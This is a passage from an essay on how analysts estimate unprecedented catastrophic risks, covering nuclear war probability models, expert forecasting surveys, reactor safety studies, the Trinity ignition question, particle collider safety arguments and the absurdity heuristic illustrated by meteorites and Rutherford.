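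American warning systems produced between 43 and 255 false alarms a year from 1977 to 1983, according to Vice. Little is publicly known about how far each one escalated. Barrett and colleagues' median estimate of the risk that a false alarm would lead to a launch was 0.9% a year, with a 90% interval from 0.02% to 7%. With 100 alarms a year, the risk would be 0.9% if about 1 in 11,000 led to a launch. That rate can't be calculated directly from the record because no alarm has led to a launch.

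In *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018) tried to cover every route to nuclear war. Their model has 14 scenarios in two main branches: a state strikes first on purpose, or it strikes because it wrongly believes it is already under nuclear attack. They also compiled 60 historical incidents and matched them to the scenarios. They declined to calculate a probability because they would have had to guess how close each incident came to war, which historians dispute.

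Luisa Rodriguez combined existing estimates in *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?*, a report for Rethink Priorities. The report is the source of the 1.1% a year for any nuclear war mentioned earlier, and it gives 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. She calls both figures "deceptively precise". The 0.38% matches the simple average of three estimates in the report: 0.9% from Barrett and colleagues, 0.24% from a 2015 survey of security experts, and 0.01% from superforecasters in 2018. More than three-quarters of that average comes from Barrett and colleagues' false-alarm model, whose estimate has the 350-fold interval. A geometric average of the same three numbers would be 0.13%.

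The US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2020 directed the Pentagon to commission a study of these methods. The resulting report, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), is skeptical about estimates of the overall risk because there is little direct evidence, the routes to war depend on each other, and much of the input has to come from experts, who have biases. The committee saw more value in narrower questions, such as how much one precaution would lower the risk compared with another. These are easier to answer because, in a single chain of steps, halving the probability of any one step halves the overall probability, whatever the probabilities of the other steps are.

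### Asking experts and forecasters

*Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), from the Forecasting Research Institute, is the largest survey of experts on nuclear risk. It asked 110 experts and 41 superforecasters for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median expert said 5%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 1% to 18.5%. The median superforecaster said 1%, and a sample of the American public said 10%.

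The survey also asked how those forecasts would change if certain events happened by 2030. The median expert saw a 5% chance of a clash between Russia and the United States that killed 500 people, and thought such a clash would roughly triple the risk. By these figures, only about 15% of the total risk (0.05 × 3.1) lies in futures where such a clash happens by 2030. The median respondent thought an accidental nuclear explosion wouldn't change the risk, and about 15% of respondents thought it would lower the risk by frightening governments into action.

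| Estimate | Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|---|
| Hellman | Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Barrett and colleagues | US–Russian war from a false alarm | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
| Rethink Priorities | US–Russian nuclear war | 0.38% |
| Rethink Priorities | Any nuclear war | 1.1% |
| Williams and colleagues, experts | More than 10 million deaths | 0.26% |
| Williams and colleagues, superforecasters | More than 10 million deaths | 0.05% |

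The last two rows spread the forecasts evenly over 20 years. The rows describe different events, so their estimates can differ. For example, a war with one or two detonations might kill far fewer than 10 million people.

Group medians hide how much individuals disagree, especially about long chains of events. The Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025) describes three workshops the think tank held in 2024, at which 36 experts and forecasters estimated how a crisis might escalate. Each scenario began with a crisis that had killed 25 people and had five further thresholds: 100 more deaths, a nuclear alert by the adversary, nuclear use by the adversary in the region, American nuclear use, and a nuclear attack on an American state. Participants estimated the probability of moving from each threshold to the next, and could add jumps that skipped thresholds.

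In one scenario involving China, participants' estimates for the last threshold differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If the crisis were replayed every second, an attack on an American state would come after about eleven seconds by one participant's numbers, and after more than 2,000 times the age of the universe by another's. Part of this gap comes from multiplying probabilities across steps. Someone who gives each of five steps a 10% chance ends up with 1 in 100,000, while someone who gives each step 1% ends up with 1 in 10 billion.

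Most participants said in discussion that escalation was hard to predict. Yet each assigned, on average, 70 to 75% of the chance of an attack on an American state to a single path out of sixteen, and they disagreed about which path. Expertise made no difference to the estimates. Participants agreed more about which steps mattered most, and the Carnegie Endowment identifies early nuclear alerts as a neglected one.

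### What near misses show

A near miss is an event that went part of the way to a disaster and stopped. Near misses should be the best evidence about the middle steps of a chain, but they are hard to interpret.

Stigler (2016) recounts in *The Danger of False Peril* that President Kennedy put the chance of war in the Cuban missile crisis at "between one in three and even". His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, thought it was about 1%. The peaceful ending does little to settle who was right. Peace had a 99% chance if the true risk was 1%, and a 60% chance if it was 40%, which is within Kennedy's range, so the outcome favors Bundy's estimate by a likelihood ratio of less than 2.

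Facts that came out later are more informative. Neither man knew that Soviet submarines near Cuba had nuclear torpedoes, or that Soviet troops in Cuba had battlefield nuclear weapons to use against an invasion. Several of Kennedy's advisers were urging him to invade. Hellman discounted Bundy's 1% estimate for this reason. How close the submarines came to firing is still disputed. In some accounts, one captain ordered his torpedo readied and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, refused to allow the launch. Baum and colleagues point out that in other accounts, Arkhipov helped calm the captain but the crew never came close to firing.

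In 1983 the Soviet satellite warning system reported five American missile launches that hadn't happened, an incident described in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019). The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. This shows that the system could fail and that whether the error reached his superiors depended on one man's judgment. We can't learn from the incident what they would have done if he had passed the warning on, including whether they would have waited for radar to confirm it.

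Chatham House, a British think tank, concludes from declassified documents and interviews that the world has been lucky, and that individuals prevented a disaster on several occasions, often by disobeying their instructions. Tertrais (2017) disagrees. In *“On the brink”—really?*, he reviewed 37 alleged crises and 12 technical incidents and concluded that, with rare exceptions, the people in charge were careful and the incidents ranged from "not-so-close" to "very distant". Rodriguez noticed that many false alarms ended when officers looked for other signs of an attack, found none and stood down. In 1960, for example, an American radar system reported a missile attack with 99.9% certainty when it had detected the rising Moon. She considers this pattern weak evidence that the checks work.

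Counting near misses won't resolve the dispute. The yearly risk is the rate of incidents times the chance that one leads to nuclear war, and a longer list of harmless incidents raises the first number and lowers the second. With 12 incidents in 76 years and no war, Laplace's rule gives a yearly risk of (12/76) × (1/14), or 1.1%. With 60 incidents, five times as many, it gives (60/76) × (1/62), or 1.3%.

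When estimating the risk of nuclear war from past incidents, it matters a lot how many safeguards were left when each incident stopped. Mechanical safeguards are the easiest to assess. In 1961 an American bomber broke up over North Carolina, and one of its two nuclear bombs went through three of its four arming steps before it hit the ground. An engineer can test the remaining switch many times and estimate how often it would fail. Human decisions can't be tested this way. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov judged a missile warning to be a false alarm, and nobody can run repeated trials to estimate how often his superiors would have launched if he had reported the attack as real.

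The false alarms in quiet periods mostly support Tertrais, since officers had time and reason to doubt them. The Cuban missile crisis fits the Chatham House view better, because several things went wrong at once. On 27 October 1962, Soviet officers shot down an American spy plane without the required permission, another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, and American destroyers were forcing Soviet submarines to surface.

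### Branches that nobody drew

An analyst can only add up the routes to disaster that are in the tree. *Fault trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) tested whether people notice when some are missing. The experimenters showed people a tree of reasons why a car might not start and asked how often each would be the cause. With the full tree, people assigned about 8% of failures to "all other problems". When the experimenters removed three major branches, including the ignition system, the share for "all other problems" should have risen to about 47% if people had noticed, but it rose only to 14%.

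Leaving out scenarios makes a risk look too small, and any of the nuclear models could make this error. The National Academies committee lists seven classes of scenario, from preemptive attack to unauthorized launch, and warns that the list is incomplete. Hellman is honest in calling his result a lower bound, but readers still can't tell how much risk it leaves out.

In the same experiments, people also made the opposite error, judging a branch more important when it was split into two. A long, detailed list of scenarios can therefore inflate an estimate if experts give each one a small probability just to avoid dismissing it.

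### Steps that depend on each other

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps is correct only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Suppose a serious false alarm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to a launch in normal times and a 1 in 100 chance during a crisis. Suppose also that crises take up 1% of the time, and that alarms are five times as frequent in them because forces are on the move. The average risk is then about six times what it would be without crises, and over four-fifths of it comes from that 1% of the time, so an estimate based only on alarms in normal times would miss most of the risk.

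The remedy is to make every probability conditional, as the National Academies recommends in a 2024 follow-up. But some of the Carnegie participants struggled with the idea even after practice, and Williams and colleagues had to drop at least one incoherent forecast each from 50 of their 151 respondents.

### Why long chains come out too low

An analyst who is unsure about each of five steps may choose 50% as a neutral figure, but multiplying the five gives about 3%, which is a confident prediction that the event won't happen. If the right figure for each step is 90%, the total is 59%. Later steps often deserve high figures because, if the earlier steps have happened, something has already gone badly wrong. With no new information, the analyst could also split the same story into ten steps at 50% each and get 0.1%.

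Long chains also leave out shortcuts. Five steps at 10% each give a total probability of 1 in 100,000. Adding a 1 in 1,000 chance of jumping straight from the first crisis to the last threshold makes the total about 100 times larger. Carnegie's decision to let participants add jumps was sensible, though making them optional may still have favored the step-by-step path. Critics have raised the same problem with Joe Carlsmith's step-by-step estimate of AI risk.

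A shorter chain is not always better, because a forecaster who estimates the whole event in one go may never think about the steps. A reasonable check is to estimate the event both as a whole and step by step and, if the answers are far apart, to look for the step or the missing route to the event that explains the gap.

### A test from nuclear power

Nobody can check the nuclear war models against outcomes, but reactor accidents have partly tested the method. The US government's 1975 Reactor Safety Study, led by the engineer Norman Rasmussen, used event trees and fault trees to estimate the risk from commercial reactors, and put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American commercial reactors had run for roughly 400 reactor-years by then, so the study's figure implied about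 a 2% chance of a meltdown by that date.

Events with a 2% chance do happen, but the chance would have been about 18% if the true rate had been 1 in 2,000. The accident was about nine times as likely under the higher rate, so it was evidence for that rate. A review panel had already concluded in 1978 that the study greatly understated its uncertainty.

The study did better on how an accident might happen. It had identified small leaks and human error as important causes of meltdowns. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open, and the operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling. The containment building, a later step in the event tree, worked as designed and held in most of the radioactivity.

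*Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) finds a similar pattern in a longer record. It compares simulations from models of this type with 99 nuclear accidents and incidents between 1952 and 2009. Events that cost more than a billion dollars were about 100 times as frequent as the models implied. The comparison is rough because the record includes many kinds of nuclear facility, but that alone is unlikely to explain a hundredfold gap.

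In a 2008 statement, Hellman compared his estimate of the risk of nuclear war to living among 200 to 5,000 nuclear power plants, assuming that a modern plant has less than a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophic failure each year. If that chance of failure were also 100 times too low, the same risk of war would be equivalent to living among 2 to 50 plants.

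## Allowing for an error in the calculation itself

The engineers behind the Reactor Safety Study calculated the chance of a meltdown on the assumption that their event trees and fault trees were right. Every calculated risk depends on an assumption of this kind. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that when the calculated risk is tiny, the chance that the argument is wrong can matter more than the result. If $X$ is the catastrophe and $A$ is the claim that the argument is sound, then

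$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \text{not } A)\,P(\text{not } A)$$

A safety report gives only $P(X \mid A)$, the risk if its argument is sound. Suppose that figure is one in a billion, but a reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument has a serious flaw and, if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. Out of a billion such reports, a million would be flawed, and 1,000 of those would be followed by a catastrophe. The sound reports would add about one more. The reader should put the risk at about one in a million, 1,000 times the reported figure.

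For moderate risks, an error in the calculation could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower as that it is higher. Suppose a model puts the risk of nuclear war at 1% a year and has a 10% chance of being wrong. The total is 1.4% if the risk when the model is wrong is 5%, and 0.91% if it is 0.1%. But an estimate of one in a billion can fall by at most one in a billion, so allowing for error nearly always raises it.

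Ord and colleagues divide what people often call model error into three kinds of mistake. The background theory may be wrong, as when Lord Kelvin calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, before anyone knew that radioactive decay was adding heat. The theory may be right but the model may leave out something important. Or someone may make a mistake in the calculation, as when NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program used imperial units and another used metric.

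### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to discuss how to build an atomic bomb. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* prints a 1991 interview in which one of them, Hans Bethe, recalled Edward Teller asking what the bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If the bomb made the air hot enough, that energy might heat the surrounding air until it fused too, and the reaction could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon headed the Los Alamos laboratory, took the train to see his superior, Arthur Compton, about it. Bethe did some calculations and found the idea "just incredibly unlikely".

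Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out a fuller calculation in a classified report in 1946, a year after the first atomic bomb test, code-named Trinity. As Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain, the reaction can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the three physicists chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger:

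- Nuclei fused whenever they came into contact. (In a second version, electrical repulsion made this rarer at low energies.)
- Each reaction released as much energy as the most energetic of the likely ones.
- All of that energy stayed where the reaction had released it.

Energy escaped mainly as X-rays from fast-moving electrons, because air is transparent to X-rays. The losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. The margin narrowed as the air got hotter, which the report called "disquieting". But no bomb then planned could heat enough air to the temperatures where the margin became thin.

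The report ended by recommending more work, given "the complexity of the argument and the absence of satisfactory experimental foundations". Physicists at Oak Ridge in Tennessee later measured the fusion of nitrogen nuclei and found it less likely than the report had assumed. The report had also left out a reaction in which neutrons from the bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon. That reaction had no bearing on whether the air would ignite, but by the 1960s bomb tests had doubled the share of that carbon in the atmosphere.

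The physicists had less evidence before Trinity. The mathematician Richard Hamming, who worked at Los Alamos, recalled that a man asked him to check the arithmetic for the probability that the test would ignite the atmosphere. Hamming found no mistakes, but he pointed out that nobody had data for the reactions at the energies involved. The man replied that he wanted the arithmetic checked, not the physics. Hamming's check therefore ruled out only one of the three kinds of mistake, the one in the calculation.

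Bethe also had a separate argument for safety. In an article first published in 1946, Bethe (2020) argued that nuclear reactions in the material around a bomb would be less frequent than in a star, where even the reaction between hydrogen and carbon is extremely slow. This argument didn't depend on the estimate of how fast air loses heat, so it gave some protection against an error in that estimate.

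### The "three in a million" figure

Many accounts of Trinity mention a three-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. The figure comes from a 1959 magazine article by the novelist Pearl Buck, who had interviewed Compton. According to the passage reprinted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than about three in a million, and "calculation proved the figures slightly less". Three in a million was therefore the most risk he would accept, but later writers have often treated it as the estimate itself. Horgan gives it as one in three million, nine times lower.

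It is doubtful that anyone calculated such a probability. Bethe wrote in 1976 that Buck had completely misunderstood Compton, and that "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* points out that many of Compton's quotes in Buck's article repeat his 1956 memoir almost word for word, which makes it unclear how much of the interview took place. The surviving report doesn't contain a probability of ignition either. It compares the rates at which hot air gains and loses energy to determine which is larger.

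A probability makes sense here only as an allowance for the calculation being wrong. Bethe's "impossible" corresponds to $P(X \mid A) = 0$, so only the second term of the formula remains. Someone in 1945 who saw a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw in the calculation, and a 3 in 1,000 chance of ignition if there was one, would have arrived at three in a million. There is no evidence that Compton reasoned this way. Teller did acknowledge the problem in a letter to Enrico Fermi a few months after Trinity. He wrote that the risk had been greater at the first test because their conclusions then rested on longer extrapolations from known facts.

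Bethe turned out to be right about the physics. In 1979, two scientists at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory calculated that no explosion could make the Earth's air or oceans burn in this way. But we can't use later knowledge to judge how confident it was reasonable to be in 1945, when nobody had measured the key reaction.

### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954, the United States detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in a test called Castle Bravo. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons and the actual yield as 15. Fallout spread over 7,000 square miles and irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

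The usual explanation is that the designers overlooked a reaction. The fuel contained two forms of lithium. The designers supposedly expected only lithium-6 to contribute much, but lithium-7 also reacted and supplied most of the extra energy. Ord and colleagues give this as their main example of a model that left something out.

That explanation now appears to be false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that modern calculations at Los Alamos show only a small contribution from lithium-7, and that colleagues at Livermore got similar results with their own codes. The explanation was easy to believe because scientists had barely studied the reaction before the test, and their estimate of how readily it happens rose more than sixfold in the next four months. Bates and Chadwick suspect some other fault in the original calculations,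 perhaps in how they described materials under extreme pressure, but say the real reason may never be known.

Castle Bravo is still a case of experts making a serious calculation error that put lives at risk. The correction makes the error harder to learn from, since nobody can say which check would have caught it. However, the designers were trying to predict the most likely yield, while Konopinski, Marvin and Teller were trying to show that even exaggerated assumptions didn't lead to ignition. A safety argument with a wide enough margin can hold despite a factor-of-two error that would ruin a prediction, so the test is weaker evidence against careful safety arguments than it first seems.

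### Particle colliders

Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened in New York State, some people worried that it might create a strangelet, a clump of hypothetical matter that could convert the whole Earth into more of itself. Physicists replied that cosmic rays have always caused similar collisions, many at much higher energies, and that the Moon and stars have survived them. One influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year of operation.

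Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in that analysis. If each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%. The second term of the formula would then exceed the calculated risk unless the chance of disaster, given an error, was below about 1 in 1.5 million.

Even taken at face value, a 2 in a billion risk of ending the world may be too high to accept. With 6 billion people alive, it amounts to 12 expected deaths a year. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent calculated that to be consistent with official policy on radiation hazards, the risk would have to be no more than about 1 in a quadrillion ($10^{-15}$) a year, even if future generations counted for nothing.

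RHIC had already run for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the cosmic-ray argument overlooked the problem now called the anthropic shadow. They corrected for it using estimates of when planets formed, and put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues treat the oversight as a demonstrated flaw in the original argument. But if Thomas's objection to the anthropic shadow is right, the Earth's survival was good evidence all along.

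The Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva raised a similar fear about tiny black holes. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Michelangelo Mangano, a physicist who worked on the safety analysis, spoke of a probability below $10^{-40}$. No human argument is reliable enough to justify an overall probability that low. The published analysis, by Steven Giddings and Mangano, gave no such number. It was more convincing because it relied on three arguments, each covering the case where the one before it failed. Several theories imply that the black holes would evaporate at once. If they didn't, they would probably keep an electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made charged black holes that got trapped in the Earth and did no harm. If they were stable and neutral, any kind that could destroy the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense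 stars that astronomers can still see.

Layers help most when they don't share assumptions. If each of three independent arguments has a 1 in 100 chance of failing, all three fail together one time in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake common to all three, all three are about 100 times more likely to fail together.

### How often are arguments flawed?

One way to estimate the chance of a flaw is to look at how often journals retract papers. Ord and colleagues cite a study of biomedical papers that found a rate of about 6 in 100,000 and estimated that it would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Ord and colleagues treat this as a lower bound, since many flawed papers are never retracted. They also looked at hospitals, where staff get the dose of a drug wrong about 1 to 2% of the time, and assumed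 that people who assess risks make a mistake in perhaps 1 in 1,000 simple calculations.

These rates come from work very unlike a collider safety report, and they don't measure how often an error overturns a paper's conclusion. Another study found errors in about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from two leading journals, but these were largely slips in rounding or copying. A slip like that rarely means that an experiment judged safe is dangerous. Someone who counts every slip as a flaw should therefore use a high chance of a flaw and a very low risk if there is one. Someone who counts only errors that overturn the conclusion should use a low chance of a flaw and a higher risk if there is one. Combining the high chance with the higher risk would overstate the total risk.

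A better reference class would be past risk assessments that can be compared with what happened. It would include the reactor models, which made the costliest accidents look much rarer than they are, and the atmospheric ignition calculation, whose conclusion proved correct. But there are too few such cases to estimate how often assessments are wrong, and writers tend to remember the dramatic failures.

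### What is the risk if the argument fails?

Ord and colleagues say the risk given a flaw is the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The table shows how much it affects the result when the calculated risk is one in a billion.

| Chance of a flaw | Total if the risk given a flaw is 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 91 million |
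| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 910 million |

If a safety argument turns out to be flawed, the forecaster has to return to what they would have believed without it, which depends on how plausible the feared mechanism is and on any other evidence. The flaw alone doesn't show that the experiment is dangerous. Past experience gives only limited reassurance. If 50 earlier experiments (an invented number) had each gone beyond anything tried before without causing a disaster, Laplace's rule would still give the next one a 1 in 52 chance of causing one. Almost any physicist would choose a much lower figure, but would have to defend it with physics, some of which the flawed argument may also have used.

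In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no model can estimate the probability that it is wrong, or what the risk would be in that case. A forecaster who allows for model error therefore has to guess both numbers, however careful the original calculation was.

They are right that the number is a guess. But anyone who leaves out the second term and treats the calculated risk as the total has set that term to zero, which is also a guess, and a very confident one. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough estimates are unavoidable when a decision can't be put off, because doing nothing is one of the options. This answers the charge that the number is arbitrary better than it answers Narayanan and Kapoor's objection that governments shouldn't impose large burdens on people based on a guess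 they can't justify.

Another objection is that the formula could be used to forbid anything, since nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to destroy it, so the two risks cancel. This reasoning works for pencils but not for strangelets, because physicists had described how running the collider, rather than leaving it off, could cause the disaster.

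They also apply the formula to their own paper. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their method is wrong and the one-in-a-billion figure should be taken at face value. The remaining 10% chance that one in a million is correct still raises the overall estimate to about one in 10 million, 100 times the original figure.

Someone who can't estimate the risk given a flaw can work out how low it would have to be for the overall risk to be acceptable. Ord and colleagues did this for the LHC. They supposed, for illustration, that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. With 6.5 billion people alive, the risk given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought assuming a figure that low would be overconfident without a further argument. Physicists could have tried to supply that argument, or asked an independent team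 to redo the analysis to reduce the chance of a flaw.

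## Dismissing a risk because it sounds absurd or like science fiction

Most people would dismiss the risk that dropping a pencil will destroy the world without calculating it, because the idea sounds absurd. Nesov and Habryka's *Absurdity Heuristic* describes this shortcut as normally very useful for detecting nonsense. It saves a lot of time, but it can also lead people to dismiss a real danger before looking at the evidence.

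Yudkowsky (2007), in *Absurdity Heuristic, Absurdity Bias*, suggests that the absurdity heuristic is the mirror image of the better-known representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how likely something is by how closely it resembles a typical case. Told about a shy man who likes order, for example, people guess that he is a librarian, although there are many more salesmen than librarians. With the absurdity heuristic, people judge an outcome less likely the less it resembles what usually happens. Yudkowsky suspects that people are especially sensitive to absurdity when it might be a sign of cheating. They react more sharply to someone who promises that a little blue man will bring them gold if they hand over their wallet than to someone who only claims to have seen a little blue man in the street. He thinks forecasts about technology also provoke the sharper reaction.

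The error can also sustain itself. In his foreword to Roberta Wohlstetter's history of Pearl Harbor, excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018), the economist Thomas Schelling wrote that American planners tend to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility they haven't seriously considered looks strange to them, so they assume it is improbable and conclude that they needn't consider it.

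### Where the heuristic misleads

Yudkowsky describes three situations in which the heuristic becomes a bias. In the first, people know the underlying laws but go by appearances anyway. Most objects fall, so a rising balloon sounds absurd, but anyone who can calculate the weight of helium and of the air it displaces should trust the calculation. In 1913 American prosecutors accused the inventor Lee de Forest of fraud, partly for his "absurd" statement that people would soon transmit the human voice across the Atlantic.

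In the second, abstract evidence, such as a set of statistics, conflicts with a simple rule. Yudkowsky's example is research suggesting that extra spending on medicine has no net effect on health, which people reject because medicine cures the sick. The finding is disputed, but someone who rejects it because it sounds wrong hasn't engaged with the dispute.

The third is the most relevant to unprecedented risks. The heuristic relies on the future looking like the present, and over fifty years it often doesn't. Yudkowsky is careful to say that this doesn't make everything possible. As far as anyone knows, none of the twentieth century's surprises violated the conservation of energy, which physicists had known since 1850. (A commenter objected that nuclear reactions do violate the 1850 version, which physicists rescued by counting mass as a form of energy.)

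### Is it worse than a coin toss?

Yudkowsky also claims that, over the last few centuries, the absurdity heuristic has done worse than "maximum entropy", and that people would have been better off saying "I don't know". On a yes-or-no question, maximum entropy means a forecast of 50%.

The logarithmic score gives a way to test this. Suppose a forecaster gives probability $q$ to every claim that sounds absurd, and a share $f$ of those claims come true. The forecaster does worse than someone who always says 50% if

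$$f\ln q + (1-f)\ln(1-q) < \ln\tfrac{1}{2}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad f > \frac{\ln[2(1-q)]}{\ln[(1-q)/q]}$$

When $q$ is 1%, the forecaster gains 0.68 points over the coin-tosser for each claim that fails and loses 3.91 for each that comes true. Their total scores are equal when about 15 out of 100 claims come true.

| Probability given to "absurd" claims | Worse than 50% if more than this share come true |
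|---|---|
| 1% | 15% |
| 0.1% | 10% |
| 1 in a million | 5% |

On the Brier score, which hardly distinguishes between small probabilities, the threshold is about 25% in every row.

Nobody knows what share of absurd-sounding claims come true, but some bold predictions have been graded. In *Futurist predictions*, Luu graded people from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists and found that Patrick Dixon was right 10% of the time, Ray Kurzweil 7% and Michio Kaku 3%. Under logarithmic scoring, someone who gave each of these predictions a 1% chance would have scored better on all three records than someone who gave each a 50% chance. Someone who gave each a one-in-a-million chance would have scored worse than the 50% forecaster on Dixon's and Kurzweil's.

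Other records look much better. A research group scored the nonfiction predictions of three science fiction writers, mostly about events at least 30 years away, for Holden Karnofsky's *The track record of futurists seems fine*. Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke each got about half right, and Robert Heinlein got around 35%. But many of these predictions weren't absurd to begin with, including Heinlein's correct prediction that there would be no time travel.

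The grading is also subjective. An admirer of Kurzweil's gave him 86%, and Luu got 7% from the list that the admirer had cited.

A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay raised a more basic objection. Yudkowsky starts from things that happened and asks whether they would once have sounded absurd. A fair test would count how many of the things that sounded absurd later happened, but people mostly forget the predictions that failed. *Against the weirdness heuristic*, an essay against rejecting ideas about AI for being weird, has the same weakness. Its author recalls imagining two technologies that soon went on sale, but this is little evidence of how often the things people imagine do so.

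Yudkowsky's claim is therefore probably wrong for someone who gives absurd claims a 1% chance, and may well be right for someone who gives them one in a million. Beating a coin toss is a low standard, though, and absurdity can be a fair reason to lower a probability without being a reason to lower it nearly to zero. If 10% of absurd claims come true, a forecast of 1% has an average score of −0.47, better than the −0.69 for 50% but worse than the −0.33 for 10%.

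### Stones from the sky

In the eighteenth century, educated Europeans heard many reports of things such as blood, milk, wool and flesh raining from the sky. Reports of falling stones seemed to be of the same kind, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Didn’t Believe in Meteorites Until 1803*. In 1769, the French Academy of Sciences received three supposedly fallen stones from independent sources, and its historian remarked on how alike they were. The chemist Antoine Lavoisier and two colleagues analyzed one of them and concluded in 1772 that it had not fallen from the sky. Their report, described in *A Missed Connection*, noted that "true physicists" had always doubted that such stones existed. Zittel (1901) writes that the French commission on a stone found at Lucé in 1768 called its fall a physical impossibility.

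Scholars had some reason to doubt that stones fell from the sky. Country people called objects they believed had come down with lightning "thunderstones", and the sociologist Ron Westrum explains in *Lightning-Stones* (1978) that scholars had correctly identified most of these as fossils and prehistoric tools. A third type, dark stones with a black crust, included some real meteorites, but scholars didn't want to look foolish by accepting a stone that resembled earlier mistakes.

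In 1794 the German physicist Ernst Chladni published a book arguing that stones and lumps of iron fall from space. Marvin (2007), in *Ernst Florens Friedrich Chladni (1756–1827) and the origins of modern meteorite research*, recounts that Chladni had spent three weeks in a library collecting reports of 18 falls. Chladni, who had trained as a lawyer, noticed that witnesses in different countries and centuries gave strikingly similar descriptions. Such agreement is much more likely if the witnesses saw the same kind of event than if each made something up. Critics still dismissed the reports as folk tales.

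Marvin thinks the book alone wouldn't have changed their minds. Between 1794 and 1798, people witnessed four more falls. In 1802 the chemist Edward Howard reported that fallen stones resembled one another but not ordinary rocks, and that both the metal in them and the mysterious lumps of iron contained nickel. In April 1803 nearly 3,000 stones fell around the town of L'Aigle in Normandy. The physicist Jean-Baptiste Biot went from village to village and found many witnesses, but no local mine or foundry that could have produced the stones. The remaining skeptics then accepted that stones fall from the sky.

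### Rutherford, Szilard and H. G. Wells

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who had discovered the atomic nucleus, gave a talk in Leicester. The Times reported the next day that he had said anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine". He based this on a calculation about experiments at his laboratory, where physicists had split atoms by firing protons at them. A proton that hit its target could release far more energy than it carried, but nearly all the protons missed, so the process used more energy than it produced.

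Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Germany, read the report in London. By his own account, he thought of a way around the problem soon afterwards, while waiting at a traffic light. Neutrons, discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so nuclei don't repel them. If some element gave off two neutrons each time it absorbed one, the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. Chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, and the first reactor ran in Chicago in December 1942, nine years after Rutherford's talk.

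In 1932, Szilard read H. G. Wells's 1914 novel *The World Set Free*, which imagined a world war with "atomic bombs" in the 1950s. Szilard later wrote that the book impressed him, but that he took it as fiction and didn't ask whether any of it could happen. After he thought of the chain reaction, he knew from Wells what it might lead to, and he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Wells drew on real physics, and dedicated the novel to a book on radium by Frederick Soddy, a former collaborator of Rutherford's.

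Rutherford's dismissal is a less clear example of the absurdity heuristic than the rejection of meteorites, because his arithmetic was right for the process he described. His mistake was to generalize from it to every possible process. He may also have been less dismissive in private. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford advised a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

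### The giggle factor

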